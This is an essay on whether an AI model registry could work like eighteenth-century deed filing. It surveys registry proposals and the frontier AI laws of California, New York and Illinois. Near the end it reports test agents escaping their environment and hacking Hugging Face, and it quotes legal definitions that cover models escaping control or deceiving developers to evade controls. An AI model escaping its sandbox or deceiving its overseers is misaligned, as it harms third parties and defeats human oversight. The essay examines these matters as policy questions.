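# Could a mandatory AI registry work like eighteenth-century deed filing?

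## How deed filing worked and what "void" meant

Deed registration, which American lawyers call recording, is the public filing of documents that transfer land or use it as security for a debt. A government office keeps the documents, or summaries of them, and lets prospective buyers and lenders inspect them. The office does not certify who owns the land. Massachusetts began this kind of filing in 1640, and the English Parliament created county registers from 1703 onwards. A buyer who left a deed unfiled risked losing the land to a later buyer who filed, and both legislatures relied on that risk to get deeds filed, with little use of inspectors or fines.

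A government that wants to know who is training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and where those models are in use, could try the same approach by requiring developers to file and making them lose something if they don't. Whether this would work for AI depends on exactly what a landowner lost by not filing, and that loss was much narrower than the word "void" suggests.

### Buyers ruined by secret sales

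Parliament described the problem in the preamble to *An Act for the publick registring of Deeds, Conveyances, and Wills* (1708), usually called the Middlesex Registry Act after the county next to London where it applied. People could transfer land by "different and secret Ways", and dishonest owners used the secrecy to sell or mortgage land that they had already sold or mortgaged. The victims were tradesmen who had saved for years to buy land or lend against it, then lost their money because of an earlier transaction they had not been told about. Their families were ruined too. The justices of the peace, gentlemen and freeholders of Middlesex had asked for the law. In Yorkshire the complaint came from borrowers. According to the attorney John Wilson, in *A Practical Treatise on the Statutes for Registering Deeds and Other Instruments*, the preamble to the West Riding Act concerned landowners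 who could not satisfy money-lenders about their security because there was no registry.

At common law, the seller of land delivered possession by a public ceremony called livery of seisin. The Massachusetts judges in *Farnsworth v. Childs* said its purpose was to give the freeholders of the county notice of the sale. Chief Justice Parsons explained in *Pidge v. Tyler* (1808) how this publicity was lost. The Statute of Uses of 1535 had the side effect of letting owners transfer land by a private bargain. Parliament responded in the same session by ordering buyers to enrol such bargains with a court or county officer within six months. But the order covered only the "bargain and sale", and lawyers had other forms of transfer. Howell (1999), in *Deeds Registration in England*, counts the lease and release, a transfer in two documents, among the products of an "almost pathological desire for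 secrecy" in English land law. Lenders tried to prevent further dealings in the land by holding the owner's title deeds until the owner repaid the loan. But deeds went missing, and a dishonest owner could duplicate them or keep some back.

In law, priority is the rule that decides which of two conflicting claims prevails. Before the registry Acts, as Wilson puts it, every deed ranked by its date or delivery, so the first transfer in time won. Open Casebook's *Recording Acts*, a chapter of a property law textbook, explains this with a Latin maxim meaning that no one can give what he does not have. An owner who had sold a field had nothing left to sell, so a second buyer's deed conveyed nothing. Courts of equity, which could soften the strict law on grounds of fairness, sometimes protected a second buyer who had not known of the first, but the loss then fell on the first buyer, who might be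 just as innocent. The two buyers had no way of finding each other before money changed hands.

### The clause and its limits

Parliament provided that for deeds made after 29 September 1709, a memorial, a short signed summary of the deed, "may be registred". But a deed was to be "adjudged fraudulent and void against any subsequent Purchaser or Mortgagee for valuable Consideration" unless its memorial was registered before the memorial of the later deed.

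Almost every word of that clause narrows the meaning of "void". A purchaser or mortgagee for valuable consideration is someone who paid for an interest in the land, including a lender who took it as security, so a nephew who received the field as a gift could not use the clause. The purchaser or mortgagee also had to acquire the interest after the unfiled deed was made, and file before the earlier buyer did. The unfiled deed kept its full effect against everyone else. The law would treat even an honest buyer's deed as "fraudulent" if he forgot to file it and a later purchaser or mortgagee met these conditions.

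Williams, in *A Treatise On The Law Of Vendor And Purchaser Of Real Estate*, a later handbook for lawyers who handled land sales, says that an unfiled deed passed the legal estate to the buyer, and only a later filed deed for value could defeat it. The seller could not reclaim the land on the ground that the deed was unfiled. Parsons, discussing the similar Massachusetts law, explained that filing exists to inform people, that the seller already knows what he has sold, and that his heirs must take the consequences of what he did.

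Filing was therefore optional, in the sense that failing to file a deed was not an offence. Darlington's *The Middlesex Deeds Registry*, a short history of the office, describes the system as compulsory, but that is hard to reconcile with the words "may be registred". The Irish Statute Book's *Registration of Deeds Act 1707* is even more explicit that filing is "at the election of the party or parties concerned". Howell reports that royal commissioners reviewing English land law in 1830 considered making registration a condition of a deed's validity, as sealing was, and decided against it.

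Buyers filed their deeds partly for fear of a crooked seller and partly because they would need the deeds on the register when they came to sell. Williams tells the buyer's lawyer to check that every document that should be on the register is there, and to make the seller file any missing one at the seller's own expense. So even a buyer who trusted the seller had to file eventually or have trouble selling. Consistent with this, Darlington found that Middlesex owners often put off filing until they wanted to sell again. A deputy registrar in Yorkshire, whom Howell quotes, said in 1859 that people there, with few exceptions, filed soon after the date of the deed, but he was describing a different county and his own office. Middlesex took in 619 memorials in 1710, its first full year, and more than three times as many ten years later. Darlington thinks that very few sales went unregistered once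 the office was running. She may be right, but London was growing quickly, and the rise in filings does not show what share of sales reached the register.

### One field, sold twice

Suppose A owns a field in Islington, in Middlesex. On 1 March 1710 B pays A £200 for it and receives a properly signed deed, but does not file a memorial of it. On 1 June A sells the same field to C for £220. C has searched the register, found nothing, and has never heard of B. C files a memorial on 3 June.

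C gets the field. Under the older rule, C would have paid £220 and got no land. Now B has that loss, though B can still pursue A for the £200 if A, who collected £420 from the two sales, can be found. If A had never made the second sale, B could have left the deed unfiled for thirty years and A still could not have used that to recover the field.

Now suppose C buys on 1 June but does not file until 20 June, and B, who has heard rumours, files on 10 June. B keeps the field, even though C bought it without knowing of B's claim. There was no deadline for filing a deed, and only the order of the two filings mattered. If B had never filed, C's filing on 20 June would have been in time, and so would a filing in 1712.

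If C never files, B keeps the field even though B never filed either, because A had already parted with the land in March and only a filed deed could undo that. Williams then supposes that C, still without filing, sells to D for £250 and D files the same afternoon. D loses to B, because the deed from A to C is missing from the register and C therefore had nothing to sell. D needs both deeds on file, and describing the missing deed in the memorial of the later one would not be enough. The holder of a lease made in 1730 tried this in *Honeycomb v. Waldron*, a case that Wilson reports. Two later filings recited the lease, but the lease itself was not on the register, and the court held that a recital was not enough. A careful buyer therefore had to see the whole chain on file, which put pressure on every seller in the chain to make sure the deeds were filed.

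Under the wording of the Act, C wins by filing first, even if C had heard about B's purchase before paying A the £220. But the courts of equity, most famously in Le Neve v Le Neve (1748), made C hold the field for B's benefit. According to Wilson's summary of the cases, the judges gave this relief only where the fraud was apparent or the notice clear and undoubted.

### Yorkshire, Ireland and Massachusetts

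Some English counties had registers of deeds, but England never had a national one. Howell dates the county registers to 1703 for the West Riding of Yorkshire, 1707 for the East Riding and Hull, 1708 for Middlesex and 1735 for the North Riding. They did not cover the cities of London and York, or leases of up to twenty-one years where the tenant lived on the land. The exemption for leases is sensible, since a buyer who visits the property will meet the tenant.

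The English Acts also gave creditors a reason to file. A creditor who won a court judgment against a landowner could normally enforce it against the land, but in the register counties, Wilson explains, the judgment bound the land only after the creditor filed a memorial of it. In Yorkshire, a creditor who filed within a few weeks could have the judgment take effect from the day it was signed.

Ireland got one office, in Dublin, for the whole kingdom. The Irish Parliament's motives were partly sectarian. According to the Irish Statute Book, it had in mind frauds practised "especially by papists", to the harm of the Protestant interest. The Irish rule was harsher than the English one. A filed deed took effect against every other disposition of the same land according to its time of filing, and the rule did not expressly require that the holder had paid for it. An unfiled deed was void against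 filed deeds and against creditors who held a judgment, at least for land that a filed memorial described. Under this rule, if B had not filed, B could have lost the land because of A's debts as well as A's dishonesty.

Massachusetts adopted this approach two generations before Middlesex, after considering fines. *Ipswich Deeds* (Sanborn and Watson, 2023) quotes the records of the colony's legislature, the General Court, which in August 1637 noted a need "to cause men to record their lands, or to fine them that neglect". The order it issued on 7 October 1640 instead made a deed's legal force depend on recording. Its purpose was to avoid fraudulent conveyances and to ensure that "every man may know what estate or interest other men may have". The court named Boston, Salem and Ipswich as the places for recording, and the Ipswich clerk was entering documents within months.

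Lowell Deeds (2013), the blog of a Massachusetts registry, says the order applied only where the seller remained in possession. Such a sale was valid only against the seller and the seller's heirs unless the parties had it acknowledged and recorded. If A had moved out and B had moved onto the field, the order did not apply to B's deed. C could see a stranger ploughing and ask what he was doing there. The danger arose when A still lived in the house and looked like the owner, so the General Court wanted those sales recorded.

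Later Massachusetts laws relied less on possession and more on the record. An order of 1652, which Parsons dates to 1651, required a deed and either delivery of possession or recording. A statute of 1697 made a recorded deed sufficient without any ceremony. An unrecorded deed was effective only against the seller and the seller's heirs, and the statute did not mention who was living on the land. Read literally, it protected far more people than the Middlesex clause did. Judges narrowed it, as English judges had done with their law, and by 1808 Parsons could cite a series of decisions under which a second buyer who knew of the first did not get the land.

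### Race, notice and race-notice

The American states inherited the device but disagreed about whether to protect C, the later buyer, if C knew of the earlier sale or was slow to file. Their recording statutes fall into three types.

Under a race statute, such as North Carolina's, the first to file wins, regardless of what anyone knew. Under a notice statute, which Massachusetts now has, a later purchaser for value beats the earlier buyer, even without filing, if they had no notice of the earlier deed when they bought. Under a race-notice statute, as in New York and California, the later purchaser must both buy without notice and file first.

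Notice includes more than actual knowledge. If B had filed on 5 March, an American court would treat C as knowing about the filing whether or not C had looked, because, as Open Casebook puts it, C should have checked. Wilson reports that English judges did not treat registration by itself as notice, so a lender who already held the legal estate as a mortgagee could advance more money without searching for charges that others had filed in the meantime. He doubted that the court's reasoning was fair.

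The table below shows what happens to the Islington field under each type of statute. In every row, B bought first, on 1 March, and C paid £220 on 1 June, before B had filed anything.

| What happened | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C did not know of B and filed first | C | C | C |
| C did not know of B; B filed on 10 June, C on 20 June | B | C | B |
| C did not know of B; neither ever filed | B | C | B |
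| C knew of B and filed first | C | B | B |

The race column shows the results under the Middlesex Act as Parliament wrote it, and the race-notice column shows them under the Act as the equity judges came to apply it.

In a race state, the judge needs to know little more than the two filing times. In the other states, somebody has to prove what C knew on 1 June, which may require witnesses and letters and cost a good deal of money. B is under more pressure to file quickly in a notice state, because B can lose the field to any innocent buyer from the moment of purchase, and filing on 10 June doesn't help against a C who paid on 1 June. Under the other types, B can still win by filing before C does. C doesn't need to file to defeat B in a notice state, but filing protects him if A sells the field a third time.

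### Filing a deed and registering a title

None of these offices checked whether A owned the field. Open Casebook gives the example of George C. Parker, a con man who specialised in selling the Brooklyn Bridge to newcomers. If his victims had taken their deeds to a recording office, the office would have filed them, but the victims still wouldn't have owned the bridge.

The buyer had to work out who owned the land from the documents. Howell describes an 1865 search of the West Riding register by someone buying from an owner who had bought in 1840. The searcher looked up the owner's name in the 1840 index, found the volume and page, and confirmed that the entry described the right property. He then traced the earlier sellers, normally going back sixty years. Next he searched under the owner's name from 1840 to 1865 for any sale or mortgage the owner had not mentioned. The register held only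 short summaries, so he had to read the deeds themselves to learn the exact effect of an earlier transaction. The search gave him an opinion about who owned the land, and he bore the loss if it was wrong.

Title registration, which came later in England, is a different system from deed filing. An official examines the documents and records who the owner is, and the state usually guarantees the entry. The registrar can then return the deeds, because a later buyer can read the entry instead. A deed office must keep everything, and by the late 1860s the West Riding deed office was taking in about 13,000 documents a year. English title registration also came with a fund to compensate people who lost out through mistakes in the register. Some rights still bind a buyer without appearing on the register.

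England moved slowly from deed filing to title registration. According to the London Archives' *Middlesex Deeds Registry*, a voluntary national land registry opened in 1862, but few people in Middlesex used it, and registration with it became compulsory in London north of the Thames in 1899. The last of the Yorkshire deed registers closed in 1976. Howell argues that title registration prevailed more because of outside circumstances than because it was inherently better.

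Someone designing an AI registry faces the same choice. A deed-style registry would record what developers declared about their models and leave customers and officials to draw their own conclusions. In a title-style registry, officials would examine each model and state on the government's authority what it was, or even that it was fit for use. That is much closer to licensing, needs expert staff, and makes the state answerable for their mistakes. A deed-style registry would cost less, but customers might mistake an entry for an approval. Eighteenth-century conveyancers knew that filing a deed did not mean anyone had approved it, but a hospital buying software might not realize this about a registered model.

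### What an AI registry would record

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. A large run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Copying the weights does not take them away from the person who had them first, so B and C can both hold the same weights, although they could not both own the field in Islington. Neighbours also can't see either of them using the weights, as they could see someone ploughing the field.

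Lawmakers are mostly interested in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so laws usually identify these models by a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. Before training starts, a developer can roughly estimate the operations for a language model of the usual design by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over a threshold of 10²⁶. If a design uses only some of its weights on each token, only those weights count.

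Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by outside customers or by the developer's own staff. Use by staff, called internal deployment, can begin long before the public hears of the model. A derivative model is made from an existing model by training it further, merging it with another model, compressing it, or training a new model to imitate its answers. For example, a firm makes a derivative model when it downloads published weights and trains them for a week on medical records, or when it pays for a few million of a model's answers and trains a smaller model on them without ever having the weights.

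## Deciding what an AI registry is for

A government can keep a register to settle disputes between people who claim the same property, or to find out what exists. The deed registers settled disputes, but most people who propose an AI registry want officials to learn who is building powerful models and what those models can do. The registry's designers have to choose between these purposes first, because the choice determines who has a reason to file.

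The economist Benito Arruñada has studied both public registers of ownership and registers that governments keep for their own administration. Tushnet (2017), reviewing his book, explains that a public record of who owns what allows the law to drop the rule that no one can give what he does not have, and to protect a later buyer who acted in good faith. Administrative registers serve other purposes, and Arruñada finds that one office doing both jobs is less efficient than separate offices would be (diseconomies of scope). His work concerns land and companies, but it is a reason to be wary of giving an AI registry both purposes.

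### Why nobody had to look for unfiled deeds

B lost the Islington field to C without any official looking for B's unfiled deed. Neither C nor any official knew the deed existed. The penalty was the loss of the whole field, so it was heaviest for the most valuable land, and Parliament never had to set its size. C had paid £220 and would go to court at his own expense to keep the field.

The threat worked slowly, since many Middlesex owners put off filing until they wanted to sell. The delay did little harm to buyers, who only needed the deeds to be on the register when they searched it. But a filing about a training run is useless to officials unless it reaches them while they can still act on it.

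### A training run has no second buyer

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and only one of them files. Filing does not give that company a right to the other's model or strengthen its right to its own. Both can sell to the same customers. If somebody stole a copy of the unregistered weights, no sensible legislature would reward the thief for filing first.

The people an unregistered model might hurt can't easily play C's role either. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but they never claimed to own the model, would have no use for it, and couldn't have protected themselves by searching the register first.

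A competitor that has filed might report one that hasn't, but it would first have to find out, and companies cannot see into each other's data centres. C didn't have to find anything out, but with AI somebody has to detect the missing filing, prove that the developer owed it, and impose a penalty.

Registers that depend on officials in this way can have large gaps. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford study of proposed AI rules, reports that almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting requirements, and that officials were reluctant to punish anyone, although late reporting could cost sponsors thousands of dollars a day. Patients have an interest in those results, but no rival company gains the rights to the drug when a sponsor fails to file.

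### Where a missed filing could cost something

Parts of the AI business do have rival claimants, and a legislature could create more.

Lenders, for example, file in the public registries for loans secured on machinery, inventory or unpaid invoices, which *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) mentions. In the United States, the lender files a short notice naming the borrower and describing the assets, and the first lender to file generally has first claim on them. Suppose a developer borrows $2 billion from a bank against its chips, then $1 billion from a fund against the same chips, and defaults when the chips are worth $1.5 billion. If only the fund has filed, it takes its $1 billion first and the bank gets the remaining $500 million. To avoid that loss, the bank will file promptly without an inspector telling it to.

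But the bank only has to state in its notice that it has a claim on the developer's computing equipment, without mentioning training. A developer that rents its chips, or buys them with shareholders' money, gives no lender a claim on them. A legislature could let a lender's claim on model weights rank ahead of other claims only if the developer had registered the model. Lenders would then insist on registration, but only from developers that needed to borrow against their weights.

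Inventors also race to file, because since 2013 a United States patent has generally gone to the first inventor to apply for it. A patent holder can stop others from using the invention but has to publish how it works. Hadfield observes that patents brought many important technologies into the open, whereas companies build most advanced AI models under trade secrecy. Developers can already apply for patents, but many evidently prefer to keep their best training methods secret.

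Patents would be a poor substitute for a registry. Patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after filing, by which time a frontier model is out of date, and a patent doesn't show whether the developer has used the method in fifty training runs or none. A dated registry entry might help a developer accused of copying prove that it had its model first, but a private time-stamping service could do the same without telling the government anything.

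Developers would have a stronger reason to file if filing protected them from lawsuits, and an Illinois bill came close to offering that. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could escape liability for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the developer also had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website before releasing the model. The New American, a conservative magazine, describes another route, in which the developer made an agreement with a federal agency and filed a certification with the state's attorney general.

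Suppose a law started this shield on the day of filing. A developer releases a model on 1 March, the model helps somebody cause a disaster on 2 April, and the developer files on 20 April. The injured people can sue, which they could not have done if the developer had filed in February. They now have C's role, because they gain what the developer loses by not filing, and they will go to court to get it. But C could search the register and decide not to buy, while the injured people had no such choice. When a developer does file on time, the government gets its information, but the people the model injures lose their claims.

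Such a shield would appeal most to rich developers that expect lawsuits. It would do little to influence a company with few assets, or one abroad that American courts cannot reach. And the more it protected developers, the less reason they would have to be careful. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the Illinois bill was unlikely to pass. The state later enacted a different law that requires independent audits, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

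A queue for government review could also create priority, because reviewers' time is scarce. If developers needed a review before release, those who filed earlier could launch earlier, and each rival ahead in the queue would delay the next developer by some weeks. Developers currently have little reason to queue. President Trump's order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

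*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would supply that authority, which could make a place in the queue very valuable. Developers would probably file early and vaguely for models they might never finish, so the office would have to consider how ready each model was as well as its filing date. A developer that kept a model for its own staff might have no reason to join the queue.

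### Three proposals for a registry

The main proposals for an AI registry aim at visibility, and Hadfield helped to write all of them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) makes the case in a short article. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in about sixty pages. Hadfield's 2026 article restates the proposal with a longer argument about why governments need registers.

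| | Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Hadfield, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of large generative models | Developers of frontier models, which must be legally recognised organisations | Developers that want to deploy a frontier model in the country |
| Which models | Those near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 | Those trained with 10²⁶ operations or 10¹⁴ tokens, or running on 10¹² active weights; from 10²³ operations in fields such as biology and cyber-attack | Initially those just beyond GPT-4, with a threshold that moves |
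| What they file | Size, training methods, training data and known capabilities | Identity and contacts; size, compute and data sources; outline of the design; hardware and security; test results; uses; monitoring after release; whether the weights are public | Compute, number of weights, amount and sources of data; tests done; known capabilities and risks |
| When | No date given, but before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public deployment, with a check twice a year | Before deployment in the country |
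| Who may read it | Government, under duties of confidentiality | Approved officials; the public can look up whether a model is registered | Government only, though business customers must be able to check registration |

Developers would keep the weights and training files, as Hadfield and colleagues specified in 2023. They wanted a secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, to hold the descriptions. A promise to keep the descriptions confidential within government would not determine which officials would read them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

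Under these proposals, a developer would gain nothing by filing before a rival. McKernon and colleagues want a registry to help governments monitor AI, enforce rules, write new ones and build expertise. Developers might welcome some of that, but none of it gives an individual company a reason to file at a particular time. The proposals therefore rely on penalties and on requiring business customers to check that a model is registered.

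The timing doesn't fully fit the purpose. The 2023 article's aim was to find out who was training the largest models, but the ban it proposed covered only deploying or using them. Unless the law also set a filing date, a developer could finish a training run and tell nobody until it wanted to deploy or use the model. McKernon and colleagues defend filing just before release. Earlier, a developer can't yet report the final compute or the model's capabilities, and it may abandon many experimental models. Release also exposes the model to far more people who might misuse it.

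They concede that a model could do harm sooner, for instance if it escaped control during testing or thieves stole its weights, and they think governments should eventually see into development as well. Others have started to ask for this. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation under which companies would tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Companies can use unreleased models for this work, so a registry that waited for public deployment could miss it. If the registry's purpose is visibility, a short notice at the start of a large training run and a fuller filing before deployment would work better than a single filing at release.

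### Seeing before regulating

Hadfield's argument for registration begins with "legibility", James Scott's term for what a state must be able to see before it can govern. Early states needed maps showing each plot of land and who owed tax on it. China's Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in the fourth century BC, and European governments did so much later. Registers of companies, professions, cars, pesticides and medical devices followed. Hadfield defines registration as a rule that a person or thing must be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in the life of a country. She argues that frontier models have become important without any such registration.

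Hadfield gives three reasons why governments can't see these models well. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so monitoring particular products, such as medical devices, does not reveal everything it can do. Scientists do not understand why the models behave as they do. And private companies hold most of the knowledge that does exist. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but cannot rebuild a frontier model to experiment on it. Leading scientists also disagree about how dangerous the models are. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want urgent action, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, considers their fears ridiculous. Hadfield argues that a government must be able to see the models to regulate them, and that it can start collecting evidence before deciding who is right.

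The historical precedents only partly support her. She writes that states needed official records of land transfers to keep track of taxes, but Parliament and the Massachusetts General Court set up their deed registers to prevent fraud, not to collect tax. The tax map is a good precedent for an AI registry, but it was never self-enforcing, because owners had good reason to stay off it.

Company registration is a closer analogy than deed filing. Hadfield stresses that a registered company must name someone to receive legal papers, so that people with a complaint know whom to sue. An AI registry could do the same for models. However, founders who register a company usually also get limited liability and a business that can own property in its own name. A developer that files under any of the three proposals gets only permission to keep doing what it could do before.

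In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues suggested that even the gaps in a registry would be informative, because most developers who mean no harm would file and the police could concentrate on those who did not. But a developer hiding a model and a developer with no model would both be missing from the registry. The police would need another way to learn that a hidden model existed, such as the records of a company that rents out chips.

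### Objections to having a registry at all

Small developers have fewer people to fill in forms. According to *AI Regulation*, much of what outsiders know about large models comes from academic research and open-source projects, so a registry that burdened these groups could leave the government knowing less. Hadfield replies that the filing should not be a major burden for large or small developers, and that a company ought to keep such records for its own purposes. McKernon and colleagues add that only a handful of companies could build models above their general threshold.

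The arithmetic mostly supports them. A university group that trains a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens uses about 8.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. But if the group worked mainly with biological data and used 3 trillion tokens, it would reach about 1.3 × 10²³ and would have to file under the lower threshold. So the objection is strongest for specialised academic work, where a shorter form or free help with filing might answer it. American legislators have also considered adjusting duties to company size. The FRONTIER Act would do this for audits, incident reports and other duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

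Sparing small developers invites the opposite complaint. Hadfield testified at a Canadian parliamentary committee hearing, transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Another speaker there pointed out that smaller models can cause some of the same harms, or worse ones. The speaker said a size limit would push the industry to just below the line, as bans on alcohol in some southern American counties put liquor stores just across the border. Hadfield's 2026 article partly answers this by explaining that her threshold marks where the government's knowledge runs out, not where danger begins. Officials could lower it as they learned more, but until then they would know no more about the smaller models than they do now.

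Many opponents fear that registration will turn into licensing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that people who would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models want developers to be free of "burdensome licensing regimes". McKernon and colleagues reject licensing and compulsory standards for the registry itself because methods for testing AI safety are immature. They also deny that a registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list measures it could make possible, including licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. The 2023 article called registration a "foundational step" for lawmakers who later wanted licences.

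The proposers can fairly say that a legislature would have to vote for each of those measures separately. But if using an unregistered model is illegal and officials can suspend a registration, they already hold much of the power of a licensing authority, even if the statute calls the system a registry. A legislature that wants only visibility could copy the deed offices and require the registrar to accept any complete filing without judging the model. It would also have to leave out the power to suspend a model for being dangerous, which Hadfield considers one of the registry's advantages.

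The most serious doubt is whether officials could use the information they received. *AI Regulation* argues that registration is most clearly useful when it informs a particular government decision, and that regulators should first ask whether a lack of information is really what holds them back. Some facts on the proposed forms are hard to interpret. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully chosen scientific papers, but it still made up false science, so officials who read only a description of its training data could have judged it far too favourably. Test results would be more informative, provided the developer ran good tests and reported them honestly.

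Hadfield replies that staff would learn to interpret the filings by working with them, and that nobody yet knows enough to specify every decision in advance. This is a reasonable defence of a small office with a short form, but a weaker one of a long form, since almost any question might turn out to be useful. McKernon and colleagues accept the point in principle and would exclude information with no clear link to the registry's goals, although their own list has eleven headings.

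*AI Regulation* accepts, despite its doubts, that a registry would help officials match accident reports to particular models. This use does not have to wait for better science. If three hospitals complain about differently named assistants that all run on the same model, officials need a register to discover the connection and a current telephone number to reach the developer.

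## Checking what developers must already file

From 1 January 2027, officials in New York and Illinois should have a current telephone number for every large frontier developer operating there, but not necessarily a list of its models. American legislators have mostly tried to make developers explain how they manage risk, while Chinese regulators have mostly tried to control what chatbots tell the public. Neither group set out to count models, though some of their rules come close to a registry.

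The federal government briefly required reports of training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them and how the model performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and Congress has not replaced the order.

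### Three state laws

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

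A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed the model for catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part, and must publish a general framework for managing such risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

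The developer publishes all of this on its own website. It can include the information in the technical description it would publish with the model anyway, and can black out trade secrets if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The transparency report need not include the training compute, the number of weights or the training data, although compute determines whether the law covers the model.

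Developers send only two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain either kind of document under the state's public records law.

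The summaries cover unreleased models, which the three registry proposals would mostly miss. But a developer could summarize the risk from its internal models as a group without saying how many it had or when it had trained them.

New York's governor signed the state's law on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended version, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's duties and cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

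Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same 72-hour deadline. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits and the published risk frameworks start in 2028. Levi and colleagues see the three laws as part of a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine is right about the contents of a transparency report, which the laws list in almost the same words.

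New York and Illinois also require a filing that California does not. In both states, from 1 January 2027, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay its share of the cost of running the system. The statement gives the developer's trading names, the address of its headquarters and of each office in the state, its main owners, and three people for officials to contact. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so at any time in the previous five years. The state office that receives the statements publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

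In both states, a developer must file before it starts a training run, because the ban covers developing a model as well as deploying one. That is earlier than any of the three registry proposals would require, but the statement describes the company rather than its models. Suppose a developer files in New York on 4 January 2027 and trains four frontier models over the next eighteen months. If its owners, addresses and contacts stay the same, it doesn't have to file there again until January 2029. Illinois would require a renewal in January 2028, but that could also leave out all four models.

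Either office might be able to change this without going back to the legislature. Under both laws, the statement must contain all the information the office requires, and New York's office may also consider additional reporting rules that would help safety and transparency. An official could therefore try to add a page to the form where developers must list each training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer might challenge that in court as a much larger duty than legislators intended, and it is hard to say who would win.

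The filing duty doesn't cover some developers. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and hardly any sales is not "large" under these laws, even if it trains the biggest model in the world. It would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. But in all three states, the civil penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large developers, so these laws set no fine for a smaller company that fails to report an incident.

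### California's first year

The first serious test of SB 53 went badly. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

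The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Two cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the developer's loss of control of the model, but only when these cause death or bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent can break into another company's computers and cost it a few million dollars without meeting any of these conditions, as long as nobody is hurt.

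Legislators wrote a broader definition in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. It also counts the theft of weights when the theft damages property. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected, and it doesn't require developers to report anything.

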